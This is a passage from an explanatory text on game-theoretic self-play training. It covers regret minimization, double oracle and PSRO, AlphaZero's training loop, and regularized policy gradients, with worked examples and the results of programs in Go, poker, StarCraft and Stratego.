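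Neller and Lanctot work through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In the first, a player throws rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. The regrets for rock, paper and scissors are therefore 0, 1 and 2, and in the next round the player chooses them with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. This time the player throws scissors and loses to rock. This adds regrets of 1, 2 and 0, so the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the new probabilities are 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6.

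The proof that this works is short. It compares each gesture with the average payoff of the player's mixture, not with the gesture the player happened to draw. Suppose the opponent throws rock again. Rock, paper and scissors earn 0, 1 and −1, and the player's mixture earns 1/6 on average, so the three regrets change by −1/6, 5/6 and −7/6. Multiply each change by the regret total before it and add:

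1 × (−1/6) + 3 × (5/6) + 2 × (−7/6) = 0

The answer is always 0, whatever the opponent does, because the probabilities are proportional to the totals and the changes are measured from the average those probabilities produce. The sum of the squares of the positive totals can therefore grow in a round by at most the sum of the squared changes. Here the sum of the squares of the positive totals goes from 14 to about 16.1.

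In rock-paper-scissors, each regret total changes by at most 2 per round, so the sum of their squares grows by at most 3 × 2² = 12. After T rounds, no regret total can exceed √(12T), and the average regret is at most √(12/T), or about 3.5/√T. The squared distance in the xy spiral grew by a fixed percentage per step, but here the sum of squares grows by at most a fixed amount, so the average regret approaches zero as T increases.

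With n actions and payoffs that span a range of D, the same argument gives an average regret of at most D√n/√T. In rock-paper-scissors, two players using regret matching therefore need at most 120,000 rounds to guarantee an exploitability of 0.01. This is more than the 4,400 rounds for fictitious play, but it is a worst-case figure, and a bound proportional to 1/√T holds in every game. The strategies in individual rounds remain erratic, as Neller and Lanctot point out, but their average again approaches equilibrium.

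### Counterfactual regret minimization

Listing every complete strategy soon becomes impossible in a game with many decisions, because each additional two-way decision doubles the number of strategies. Even in Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, each player has six information states with two actions each, and so 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies.

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization, which avoids listing every complete strategy by running a separate copy of regret matching at each information state. The local regrets must be defined so that keeping them low also keeps regret low over the whole game. This is difficult because what a player should do at one point depends on how play gets there and what happens afterwards.

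They used the counterfactual value of an action, which is a sum over the situations the player might be in at that information state. Each situation contributes the product of two numbers. The first is the probability that chance and the opponent's actions would lead there if the player tried to reach it. The second is the player's expected payoff after taking the action there, with both players using their current strategies from then on. The action's regret is its counterfactual value minus that of the player's current mixture of actions.

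The player's own probability of reaching the information state is deliberately left out. If it were included, a player who had stopped visiting a state would record no regrets there and would never learn that a different action made the state worth visiting. The opponent's probability is included, so the regrets at a state do not change if the opponent's current strategy never leads there.

In Kuhn poker, the deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts 1 chip in the pot and receives a card. Player 1 can check or bet 1 more chip. After a bet, player 2 can fold or call. After a check, player 2 can check or bet. If player 2 bets, player 1 can fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

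Suppose both players start by choosing every action with probability ½. Player 2 holds the queen, and player 1 has bet. Player 1 must have the jack or the king. Each deal has a 1/6 chance, and player 1 bets half the time with either card, so each case has a weight of 1/12.

| Player 2's action | Payoff if player 1 has the jack | Payoff if player 1 has the king | Counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|---|
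| Fold | −1 | −1 | −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6 |
| Call | +2 | −2 | 2/12 − 2/12 = 0 |

Player 2's current mixture is worth −1/12, halfway between the values of calling and folding. Calling therefore has a regret of +1/12 and folding has a regret of −1/12. Only calling has positive regret, so on the next pass player 2 always calls with the queen.

This overshoots, since in equilibrium player 2 calls with the queen only a third of the time. Player 1 overshoots too. Against an opponent who folds half the time, bluffing with the jack loses less than checking, so after the first pass player 1 always bets with it. On the second pass, player 2 calls all of those bets. Betting with the jack now loses 2 chips, whereas checking and then folding loses 1. Once these regrets are added to the earlier ones, player 1's probability of bluffing falls to 37.5%, still above the equilibrium maximum of a third. The strategies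 keep swinging like this while their averages converge.

Small local regrets guarantee a small overall regret because the advantage of the player's best strategy in hindsight can be divided among individual decisions. The gain the player could have made by acting differently from some information state onwards has two parts. The first comes from changing the action at that state and then playing as before, and it is at most the local regret. The second comes from changing later actions, and the same reasoning applies to it at each of the player's next information states. Repeating the argument to the end of the game shows that the total regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets.

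The local regrets can be added together because they are in the same units: each information state's weight already includes the probability of reaching it from the player's previous one. No state is counted twice as long as players never forget what they have seen and done, because then only one sequence of a player's own actions leads to each state.

Zinkevich and colleagues combine this with the bound for regret matching to show that a player's average regret is at most D × N × √n/√T, where N is the player's number of information states and n is the largest number of actions at any of them. The bound grows in proportion to N, while the number of complete strategies grows exponentially with N. The bound is still cautious. In Kuhn poker D is 4, N is 6 and n is 2, so guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 could take about 11.5 million passes through the game.

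The method did better in practice when Zinkevich and colleagues applied it to a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which they grouped similar hands together. This version had 1.65 trillion states, about a hundred times as many as researchers had previously handled, and 57 million information states. On each pass, the program drew one sequence of card groups at random and updated only the 18,496 states that sequence made possible. After 200 million passes, it had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, but the exploitability was already below 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand. After 2 billion passes, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the exploitability was 2.2 thousandths. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. These figures apply only to the simplified game, and an opponent in real hold'em could exploit distinctions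 between hands that the grouping had removed.

### The double oracle method

McMahan, Gordon and Blum took a different route, relying on the fact that many strategies in a large game are never worth considering. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), they introduced the double oracle method, named after its two "oracles", procedures that find a best response for each player. It starts with one strategy per player and then repeats these steps:

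- Find an equilibrium of the small game in which the players may use only the strategies collected so far.
- For each player, find a best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, this time allowing every strategy in the full game.
- Add these best responses to the collection, and stop if both are already in it.

If neither player has a new strategy to add, neither can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full one. In a finite game the process has to end, at the latest when the collection contains every strategy. It can also stop early with a known margin of error, because the payoffs of the two best responses give upper and lower limits on the value of the game.

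In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start the double oracle method with only rock. The best response is paper, so both add it. When only rock and paper are available, both players choose paper, and the best response to that is scissors, so both add it too. With all three gestures available, the equilibrium is to play each one a third of the time. The method finds this equilibrium exactly after adding two gestures, whereas fictitious play only approaches it, because the double oracle method solves each small game outright and can change the weight of an old strategy at once, without waiting for a long record of play to shift.

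McMahan and his co-authors tested the method on a robot that had to cross a building while an opponent placed a hidden sensor to watch it. A pure strategy for the robot is a complete route, and there are far too many routes to list. On a map of 135 by 113 squares with 92 sensor placements, the method finished in 30 iterations and 18 seconds. Solving the whole problem as a linear program took 8,713 seconds, although the computer was running short of memory, which exaggerates the gap. On a map of 54 by 45 squares with 32 placements, the method took 1.9 seconds and the linear program took 56.8.

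The method is fast when an equilibrium needs few strategies and the best responses lead to them quickly. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, showed how slow it can be otherwise. In one of their games, both players name a whole number from 0 to some limit. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the highest number allowed.

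If both players start with 0, the best response is 1, because it wins 2 points and any larger number wins only 1. Once 1 is in the collection, both players choose it, and the best response is 2. The method adds one number at a time and has to collect all of them. Starting from random numbers doesn't help much, since about a quarter of the time both players start in the lower half.

This matters because the game can be much smaller than its list of numbers. Zhang and Sandholm let the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. The number of states then grows only in proportion to the number of digits, while the number of iterations doubles with every digit. With 30 digits, there are about a billion numbers to climb through, although the answer is obvious from the rules.

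Zhang and Sandholm found that the method can also take exponentially long in games represented as a tree of moves, such as poker, but their proof for these games assumes that the method makes the least helpful choice whenever best responses or small-game equilibria are tied. Other researchers have designed variants for such games whose number of iterations grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. Zhang and Sandholm also report that the original method usually converges fast in practice, reaching strong play within tens or hundreds of iterations even in games far too large to list. Each iteration can still take a lot of computation, since finding a best response in a large game may mean training a new program to beat the current one.

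## How is self-play made to work in games too large to enumerate?

Counterfactual regret minimization keeps a record for every information state, and no computer could hold such a table for chess or Stratego. Programs for large games instead use a neural network, which can generalize from similar positions to ones it wasn't trained on. But correcting the network's output for one position also changes its output for others, while the proofs for small games assume that each table entry can be changed without affecting the rest. How much trouble this causes depends a good deal on whether the game hides information.

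### AlphaZero's training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a program that learns chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move, along with a number v, the expected result for the player to move. Training repeats four steps:

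1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulated lines of play from the current position. The simulations favour moves with a high p, moves that have led to positions with a high v, and moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
2. The program counts how often the simulations tried each move, turns the counts into probabilities π, and draws its move from them. It chooses moves for both sides in this way.
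3. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. The program adjusts the network so that, in the positions of that game, v comes closer to z and p comes closer to π.

The adjustment reduces a quantity called the loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c × (sum of the squared network weights)

The term that sums over the possible moves is smallest when p equals π. The last term, scaled by a constant c, discourages extreme weights.

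Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, with v = 0.2. The simulations try them 200, 560 and 40 times, so π is 25%, 70% and 5%. If the player goes on to win, the first term is 0.64 and the second is about 1.09. The second term would have been at its minimum of 0.75 if p had matched π. The update therefore raises v and shifts probability towards the second move. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts from a better guess and can use more of its 800 simulations on the positions that follow that move.

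An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of games against the previous best. AlphaZero always plays with its latest network instead. It adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so it sometimes tries moves the network rates poorly. In chess, training took nine hours and 44 million games. Five thousand specialized chips generated the games for each version of the program, and another 64 trained the network.

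The search values a move by averaging over the positions it has examined after that move. Conventional chess programs assume the best reply at every turn, so a single badly misjudged position can determine the value of a move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks better because the networks' errors partly cancel.

AlphaZero does not average its strategies over the course of training, and in principle it does not need to. If the network were replaced with a table that had an entry for every position, and the search examined every move, training would fill in the correct values backwards from the finished games, as in the calculation that would solve chess in theory. Later training could not undo this, because in a game of perfect information the best move in a position does not depend on how the players got there or on what they would have done elsewhere.

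This argument does not apply to a neural network. Training on one position can worsen the network's evaluation of another, and 800 simulations cover a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Self-play may also reach some positions too rarely to correct the network's errors there. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero by having it play matches, but did not prove that its training loop reaches an equilibrium.

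### Why hidden information is harder

In Kuhn poker, suppose player 1 always bets with the king, and player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. If player 1 never bluffs with the jack, calling loses 2 chips. If player 1 always bluffs with the jack, calling breaks even on average. If player 1 bluffs with it a third of the time, calling loses 1 chip on average, the same as folding. So calling with the queen has no fixed value for a network to learn. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that the value of a decision depends on what the players would have done with other hidden information, as well as on what they do next.

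The most successful poker programs reason about every hand a player might hold. This is manageable in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces, and the computation the method requires grows with that number.

Without such a device, a program that keeps moving towards whatever works against its latest version may cycle through the same strategies. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) separates this problem from ordinary differences in skill by splitting the results between players into a transitive part, which comes from differences in ratings, and a cyclic part, in which every player's results average to zero.

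Suppose program A beats program B by 0.6 points per game on average, B beats C by 0.6, and A and C draw. If each program's rating is its average result against all three programs, with a game against itself counted as a draw, the ratings are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C.

| Match | Average result | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| B against C | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
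| C against A | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 0.4 points. A is the strongest program overall, but C does better against it than the ratings predict.

In a purely transitive game, a program that learns to beat its latest version has a higher rating and therefore beats all its earlier versions too, so naive self-play is enough. In a purely cyclic game, beating the latest version is no sign of progress, because the new version may lose to one abandoned long ago. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed improving a population of programs together. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every gesture loses to another, but a population containing all three can counter any gesture.

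Most games have both parts. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) proposed that the two fit together in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle, where there are many ways to play moderately well, and narrow again near perfect play. They found roughly this shape when they sampled strategies from a range of games, although the result depends partly on the sampling method.

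Suppose five styles of play are at the same skill level. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E and E beats A, and any strategy from the next level up beats all five. A program that starts with style B and trains only against itself can move to A, then E, D, C and back to B without ever improving. If it trains against all five at once, switching between them doesn't help, because each loses to one of the others, and it must reach the next level to beat them all. A training population therefore has to be large enough to cover the cycles at its current level, and the middle levels need the most opponents.

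### Choosing the training opponents

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes many training systems as two nested loops. The inner loop trains one program against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop decides which opponents are in the pool and how often each one plays. In naive self-play, the pool contains only the program's current version.

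*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) adapted fictitious play to neural networks. Its method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), gives each player two networks. The first learns an approximate best response to the current opponent: it estimates how much each action will earn and usually plays the action with the highest estimate. The second learns to imitate the choices the first has made throughout training, so it approximates the average strategy, and the designer keeps this network when training ends.

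During training, each player uses its best-response network in a minority of games, commonly 10%, and its imitator in the rest. The opponent therefore mostly faces the average strategy, as fictitious play requires, while the best-response games supply new examples to imitate. The program stores these examples in a memory that may hold 2 million. Once the memory is full, a new example replaces a random old one with a probability that falls as training goes on. Every example from the run then has the same chance of being in the memory, so the imitator does not copy only recent play. A strategy that reaches a decision more often also leaves more examples there, which gives it roughly the extra weight that a correct average requires.

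Heinrich and Silver tested Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) on Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck and two rounds of betting. NFSP approached an equilibrium, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged.

Lanctot and colleagues did the same for the double oracle method in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with a single random strategy for each player. It then repeats three phases, which *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) calls complete, solve and expand:

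- Play games between all the stored strategies to fill in a table of average results.
- Find a mixture of the stored strategies for each player, usually an equilibrium of the game in the table.
- Train a new network against the opponent's mixture, and add it to the store.

The rule for weighting opponents in the middle step determines which method PSRO becomes. If the rule puts all the weight on the newest opponent, each new policy is a best response to the previous one, and PSRO can cycle forever. If it weights all stored opponents equally, PSRO becomes a form of fictitious play. If it takes the weights from an equilibrium and the best responses are exact, PSRO is the double oracle method.

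Best responses trained as neural networks are only approximate. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that training a new network takes a great deal of data and may not produce a good response, especially in complex games. This makes the double oracle method's stopping test unreliable, because a new network may fail to beat the mixture either because the mixture is an equilibrium or because training failed. Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation. When each player has ten strategies, adding one more to each side creates 21 new pairings, or 21,000 games at 1,000 games per pairing. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the method's main computational burden.

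Vinyals and colleagues (2019) used a more elaborate pool, called a league, to train AlphaStar, a program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. Straka and colleagues list three kinds of agent in the league. Main agents are the ones the designers want to improve. Main exploiters train against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters look for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The league periodically saves frozen copies of its agents and keeps them as opponents, so a main agent that forgets how to beat an old copy risks losing to it.

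Playing every saved copy equally often would waste games on opponents that an agent already beats easily. The league therefore favours harder opponents, for example by weighting each one by the square of the agent's chance of losing to it. If an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, they receive about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. Unlike PSRO, the league does not need to solve a table for an equilibrium, but it also lacks the double oracle guarantee.

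### Pulling the spiral inward

Each of these methods adds work, since the designer must average strategies, store old opponents or repeatedly train a new best response. Regularized policy gradient methods keep the simple loop of naive self-play but change the learning rule so that the players' strategies converge.

In the xy game, a small pull towards zero was enough to turn the outward spiral inward. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the pull has strength 0.2, so that the pull subtracts 0.2 times each player's own number from the direction of that player's step. Each step then multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.98² + 0.1² = 0.9704, a fall of about 3%.

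The strength of the pull limits how large the steps can be. For a pull of strength a and step size s, the multiplier is (1 − sa)² + s², which is below 1 only if s is less than 2a/(1 + a²). A pull of 0.2 allows steps of up to about 0.38, but a pull of 0.02 requires steps below 0.04, so steps of 0.1 would make the players spiral outward again.

In a real game, the designer doesn't know where the equilibrium is, so the pull has to be towards some other strategy. Suppose the pull is towards (1, 0), with strength 0.2. The players then settle at about (0.04, −0.19), where the pull exactly offsets each player's incentive to move. This is much closer to the equilibrium than (1, 0) is, but still about 0.2 away.

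One remedy is to move the target to the point where the players settled, and start again. In this game, each round brings the players about five times closer to the equilibrium, so they are 0.04 away after the second round and less than 0.01 away after the third. Regularized Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, which Perolat and colleagues (2022) used to train a Stratego program, is based on this idea. R-NaD penalizes a player for choosing an action with a higher probability than a reference strategy would, and gives the opponent an equal bonus, so the altered game is still zero-sum. After a period of training, the current strategy becomes the new reference.

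Another remedy is to weaken the pull gradually while shrinking the steps. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows this. Rudolph and colleagues write its update as

πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ E q(A) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ) ]

Here πₜ is the current strategy, q(A) is the estimated value of action A, and E means the average when π chooses the action. KL(π, ρ) is the average of log(π/ρ) over actions drawn from π. It measures how far π is from ρ and is zero when they are the same. The strategy ρ is the "magnet" that pulls the player with strength α, and η is the step size. The three terms reward high-value actions, penalize distance from the magnet, and penalize large changes from πₜ.

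At a single decision, a little calculus gives the solution: the new probability of A is proportional to

[ πₜ(A) × ρ(A)^(αη) × e^(η q(A)) ]^(1/(1 + αη))

Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors choose rock 50%, paper 25% and scissors 25% of the time, so the three gestures are worth 0, 0.25 and −0.25 respectively. If the magnet assigns each gesture a probability of one third, with α = 0.2 and η = 0.5, the new probabilities are about 48.3%, 28.8% and 22.9%. Without the magnet they would be 49.8%, 28.2% and 22.0%. Both updates shift weight towards paper, the current best response, but the magnet also reduces rock further and keeps scissors from falling as far, which will matter once the opponent switches to paper.

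If the updates settle while α stays fixed, the probability of each action A is proportional to ρ(A) × e^(q(A)/α). With a uniform magnet and α = 0.2, an action worth 0.1 less than the best one is chosen 61% as often. With α = 0.02, it is chosen less than 1% as often. A strong magnet steadies the learning but makes the player choose inferior actions too often, so the designer has to weaken it.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues used this principle to train Ataraxos, a program for Stratego. Training began with strong regularization and large updates and ended with weak regularization and small updates. When they reduced the regularization too quickly, Ataraxos improved fast and then lost most of its randomness, after which it learned little more and was often easy to exploit. When they reduced it too cautiously, its play remained underdeveloped.

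Ataraxos also searches during a game, somewhat as AlphaZero does. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. The program samples possible boards from these predictions, tries each candidate move on them, and plays on for up to 40 moves before estimating the result. It then applies one more step of magnetic mirror descent at the current decision, using those estimates as q, and draws its move from the resulting probabilities, because always taking the move with the highest estimate would make it predictable.

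### Comparing the methods

The most widely used policy gradient method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has a counterpart to each term in magnetic mirror descent. It raises the probability of actions that do better than expected. It usually has an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness that acts much like a pull towards choosing all actions equally often. It also limits how much one update can gain from changing an action's probability, typically by ignoring gains beyond a 10% or 20% change. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO's poor reputation in games with hidden information came from badly chosen settings.

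They tested this on seven algorithms:

- NFSP, PSRO and R-NaD.
- ESCHER, which adapts counterfactual regret minimization to neural networks.
- Three generic policy gradient methods: PPO, a variant called phasic policy gradient (PPG), and magnetic mirror descent.

They chose five games large enough to need generalization but small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. One was liar's dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players take turns making bolder claims about all four. The other four were "classical" and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which neither player sees the other's moves. A player who tries to use an occupied cell chooses another in the classical versions and loses the turn in the abrupt ones. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, which most earlier papers had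 relied on. Leduc is a poor test of how a program will handle situations it has never seen, because the game is so small that the program meets the same situations repeatedly and can learn a precise answer for each.

For each algorithm and game, the study tested 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. Because the best of 50 results is partly luck, it then reran the best five combinations with ten new seeds each, adding 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole study took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

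None of the four specialized algorithms outperformed the generic policy gradient methods, which performed about as well as each other. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to the generic methods in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most games, but it sometimes found an exact equilibrium in classical dark Hex. Classical dark Hex may have suited PSRO because it is the only one of the five games in which the first player can force a win without randomizing, and PSRO's best-response networks learn to pick one action in each situation. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

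PPO got its best average results with an entropy bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Someone who used those defaults could easily have concluded that PPO itself did not work.

The older methods may struggle partly because of the algorithms they are based on. Rudolph and colleagues ran exact versions of these algorithms, without neural networks, on abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. After 512 iterations, fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.29, while counterfactual regret minimization had reached 0.016. Each iteration of NFSP and PSRO also requires a fresh round of learning. Training each PSRO best response for longer did not help, because fewer of them then fit within the same 10 million steps.

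Rudolph and colleagues caution that their results do not settle the question. Four of their five games resemble one another, and the algorithms' ranking varied even among the five. They tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimization, although dozens of variants exist, particularly of PSRO. The older methods might have done better with settings outside the range the researchers searched, and preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps.

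The methods' starting points were also not equally favourable. The search varied most settings between an eighth and eight times their default. For the generic methods, the default entropy bonus came from the paper on magnetic mirror descent, which had already used two of these games, whereas NFSP's defaults came mostly from an example for Leduc poker. Sokota co-wrote both that paper and this study. The team published all its runs and code so that others could check the tuning. The study is strong evidence that generic policy gradients deserve serious consideration in such games, but weaker evidence that the alternatives are inferior.

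Straka and colleagues tested this at a larger scale. They used PPO with an entropy bonus to train a program for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The program trained only against its current version, without a league, human games or rewards for intermediate goals. It became one of the strongest players of the two-player game, but they did not train a league for comparison.

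Averaging still helped them, but they averaged the network's weights. After training, they played with a running average over roughly the last thousand updates. From the 4,000th update onwards, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint, by 65 Elo points on average, which corresponds to scoring about 59%. The regret argument does not explain this improvement, because an average of weights is not an average of strategies. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging the weights smooths out abrupt changes and preserves skills against opponents the program no longer meets.

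### Reducing noise in the learning signal

Even when a policy gradient method is heading in the right direction, it has to estimate from a limited number of games which actions were good. Fan and Farina (2026) argue in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that PPO's usual estimate is needlessly noisy when the players randomize.

PPO needs an estimate of each action's advantage, which is how much more the action earns on average than the player's current strategy does in the same situation. In matching pennies at equilibrium, heads and tails both earn 0 on average, so both have an advantage of 0. But if player 1 chooses heads and player 2 then tosses a coin, player 1 earns either +1 or −1. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the standard method, can attribute that result to player 1's choice even though it came from player 2's coin. Averaging over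 many games reduces this error, but it takes about 10,000 games to bring the typical error down to 0.01.

This noise tends to fade in a single-agent task, because the agent explores less as it learns, but it persists in a game with hidden information, where an equilibrium strategy may need to randomize forever. It remains even if the program knows the exact value of every situation, because both players' later actions can still turn out better or worse than average.

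To fix this, Fan and Farina train a network to estimate the value of each action separately. The network receives both players' hidden information, but only during training. When a player later draws an action at random, their method replaces the effect of that draw with the average over all the actions the player might have chosen. In the coin example, this makes the estimated advantage of heads exactly 0 in every game if the value estimates are correct. They prove that when later random choices affect the result, sufficiently accurate value estimates make the new advantage estimates more accurate than those of GAE with exact values.

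They tested the method on liar's dice and the abrupt versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and dark Hex, with five seeds each. Its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of PPG, magnetic mirror descent and two forms of PPO, and it used about 5% more computation. All the competitors were policy gradient methods, so the result shows how to improve that family but not how it compares with PSRO or NFSP.

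The method needs a list of possible actions short enough to average over. In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, a turn can offer up to 27,472 options, so Fan and Farina had to divide each turn into smaller decisions with at most 35 options each. Researchers have proved that regularized policy gradients approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games in time polynomial in the number of states, but Fan and Farina note that no general convergence theorem covers their method or PPO when a neural network represents the strategy.

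## Which results made self-play the standard approach?

No theorem guarantees that a large neural network trained by self-play will approach an equilibrium, so researchers adopted the method mainly because the programs won. The most influential wins came in Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid to surround the most territory. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had found good rules of thumb for judging Go positions, as programmers had for chess, so a program had to learn from recorded games or from self-play. Self-play alone was not enough to produce a strong player, and two earlier programs that used it, NeuroGo and RLGO, only reached the level of a weak amateur.

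### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, developed by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. All three versions first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play.

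AlphaGo Zero started from random play and trained without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe two training runs in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The first produced 4.9 million games over three days. The resulting program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialized chips during the match to its opponent's 48. The second run used a larger network and produced 29 million games over 40 days. That program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

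AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that were previously unknown. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and that human beginners learn early.

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a database of human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. The result is good evidence that self-play beats pure imitation, but it doesn't show whether starting with human games before switching to self-play makes a program weaker. AlphaGo Master had trained that way, but it also used hand-designed features, so its 89–11 defeat doesn't isolate the effect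 of the human games.

Better network design also contributed to the 100–0 result. When the researchers trained different designs on the same games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the older program's two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead is expected to score about 97%.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi and Go, changing only the amount of random noise in its search between games. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not use the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. DeepMind published a first set of matches in 2017 and a fuller evaluation a year later, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) summarize in *AlphaZero*.

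| Game | Opponent | First matches (100 games each) | Later evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | Won 91.2% |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | Won 61% |

In the first chess match, each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. The later match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also won matches that started from common human openings, and matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a library of prepared openings. Most of the 1,000 games were drawn, so AlphaZero scored about 57% when draws count as half, a smaller lead than its wins and losses alone suggest.

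Conventional chess programs examined about a thousand times as many positions per second as AlphaZero and used evaluation rules that experts had refined over decades. AlphaZero surpassed one of these programs, Stockfish, after four hours of training. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a general method could also be strong.

### Poker, StarCraft and Dota

Two programs beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. DeepStack, by Moravčík and colleagues, played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016. It won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands against four professionals in January 2017 and won 147 thousandths per hand. By comparison,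 a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. Libratus faced specialists in the two-player game, so its lower winnings don't make it the weaker program.

Libratus and DeepStack did not learn from human games, but their methods differed from AlphaZero's. Libratus computed its main strategy with a form of counterfactual regret minimization. Overnight during the match, it worked out better replies to bet sizes its opponents had used. DeepStack's designers generated millions of random poker situations, solved them approximately with a related algorithm, and trained networks on the answers. DeepStack is therefore better evidence for aiming at an equilibrium than for learning from complete games of self-play.

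AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, which put it above 99.8% of ranked human players. It first learned to imitate human games, then trained against the league of current and past opponents described earlier, with extra rewards for following openings that people had used. AlphaStar showed that self-play could take a program well beyond the strategy it had copied from people, but it did not show that the program could have reached that level from random play.

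OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Two games are too few to show how large its advantage was, but it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against members of the public. Straka and colleagues point out that it learned without human demonstrations but relied on playing some of its training games against past versions of itself and on frequent rewards chosen by its designers, in addition to the final result.

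### Stratego

Perolat and colleagues trained DeepNash by self-play, without human games. It won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website in April 2022. Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival program Ataraxos, give several reasons to discount that result. Most strong players had left the site by then. The opponents did not know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses typical of one. They also did not know that its strategy was fixed, which meant they could safely repeat a trick that had worked once.

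At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of its highest-ranked opponents, including Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. When the Ataraxos team later proposed a match between the two programs, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

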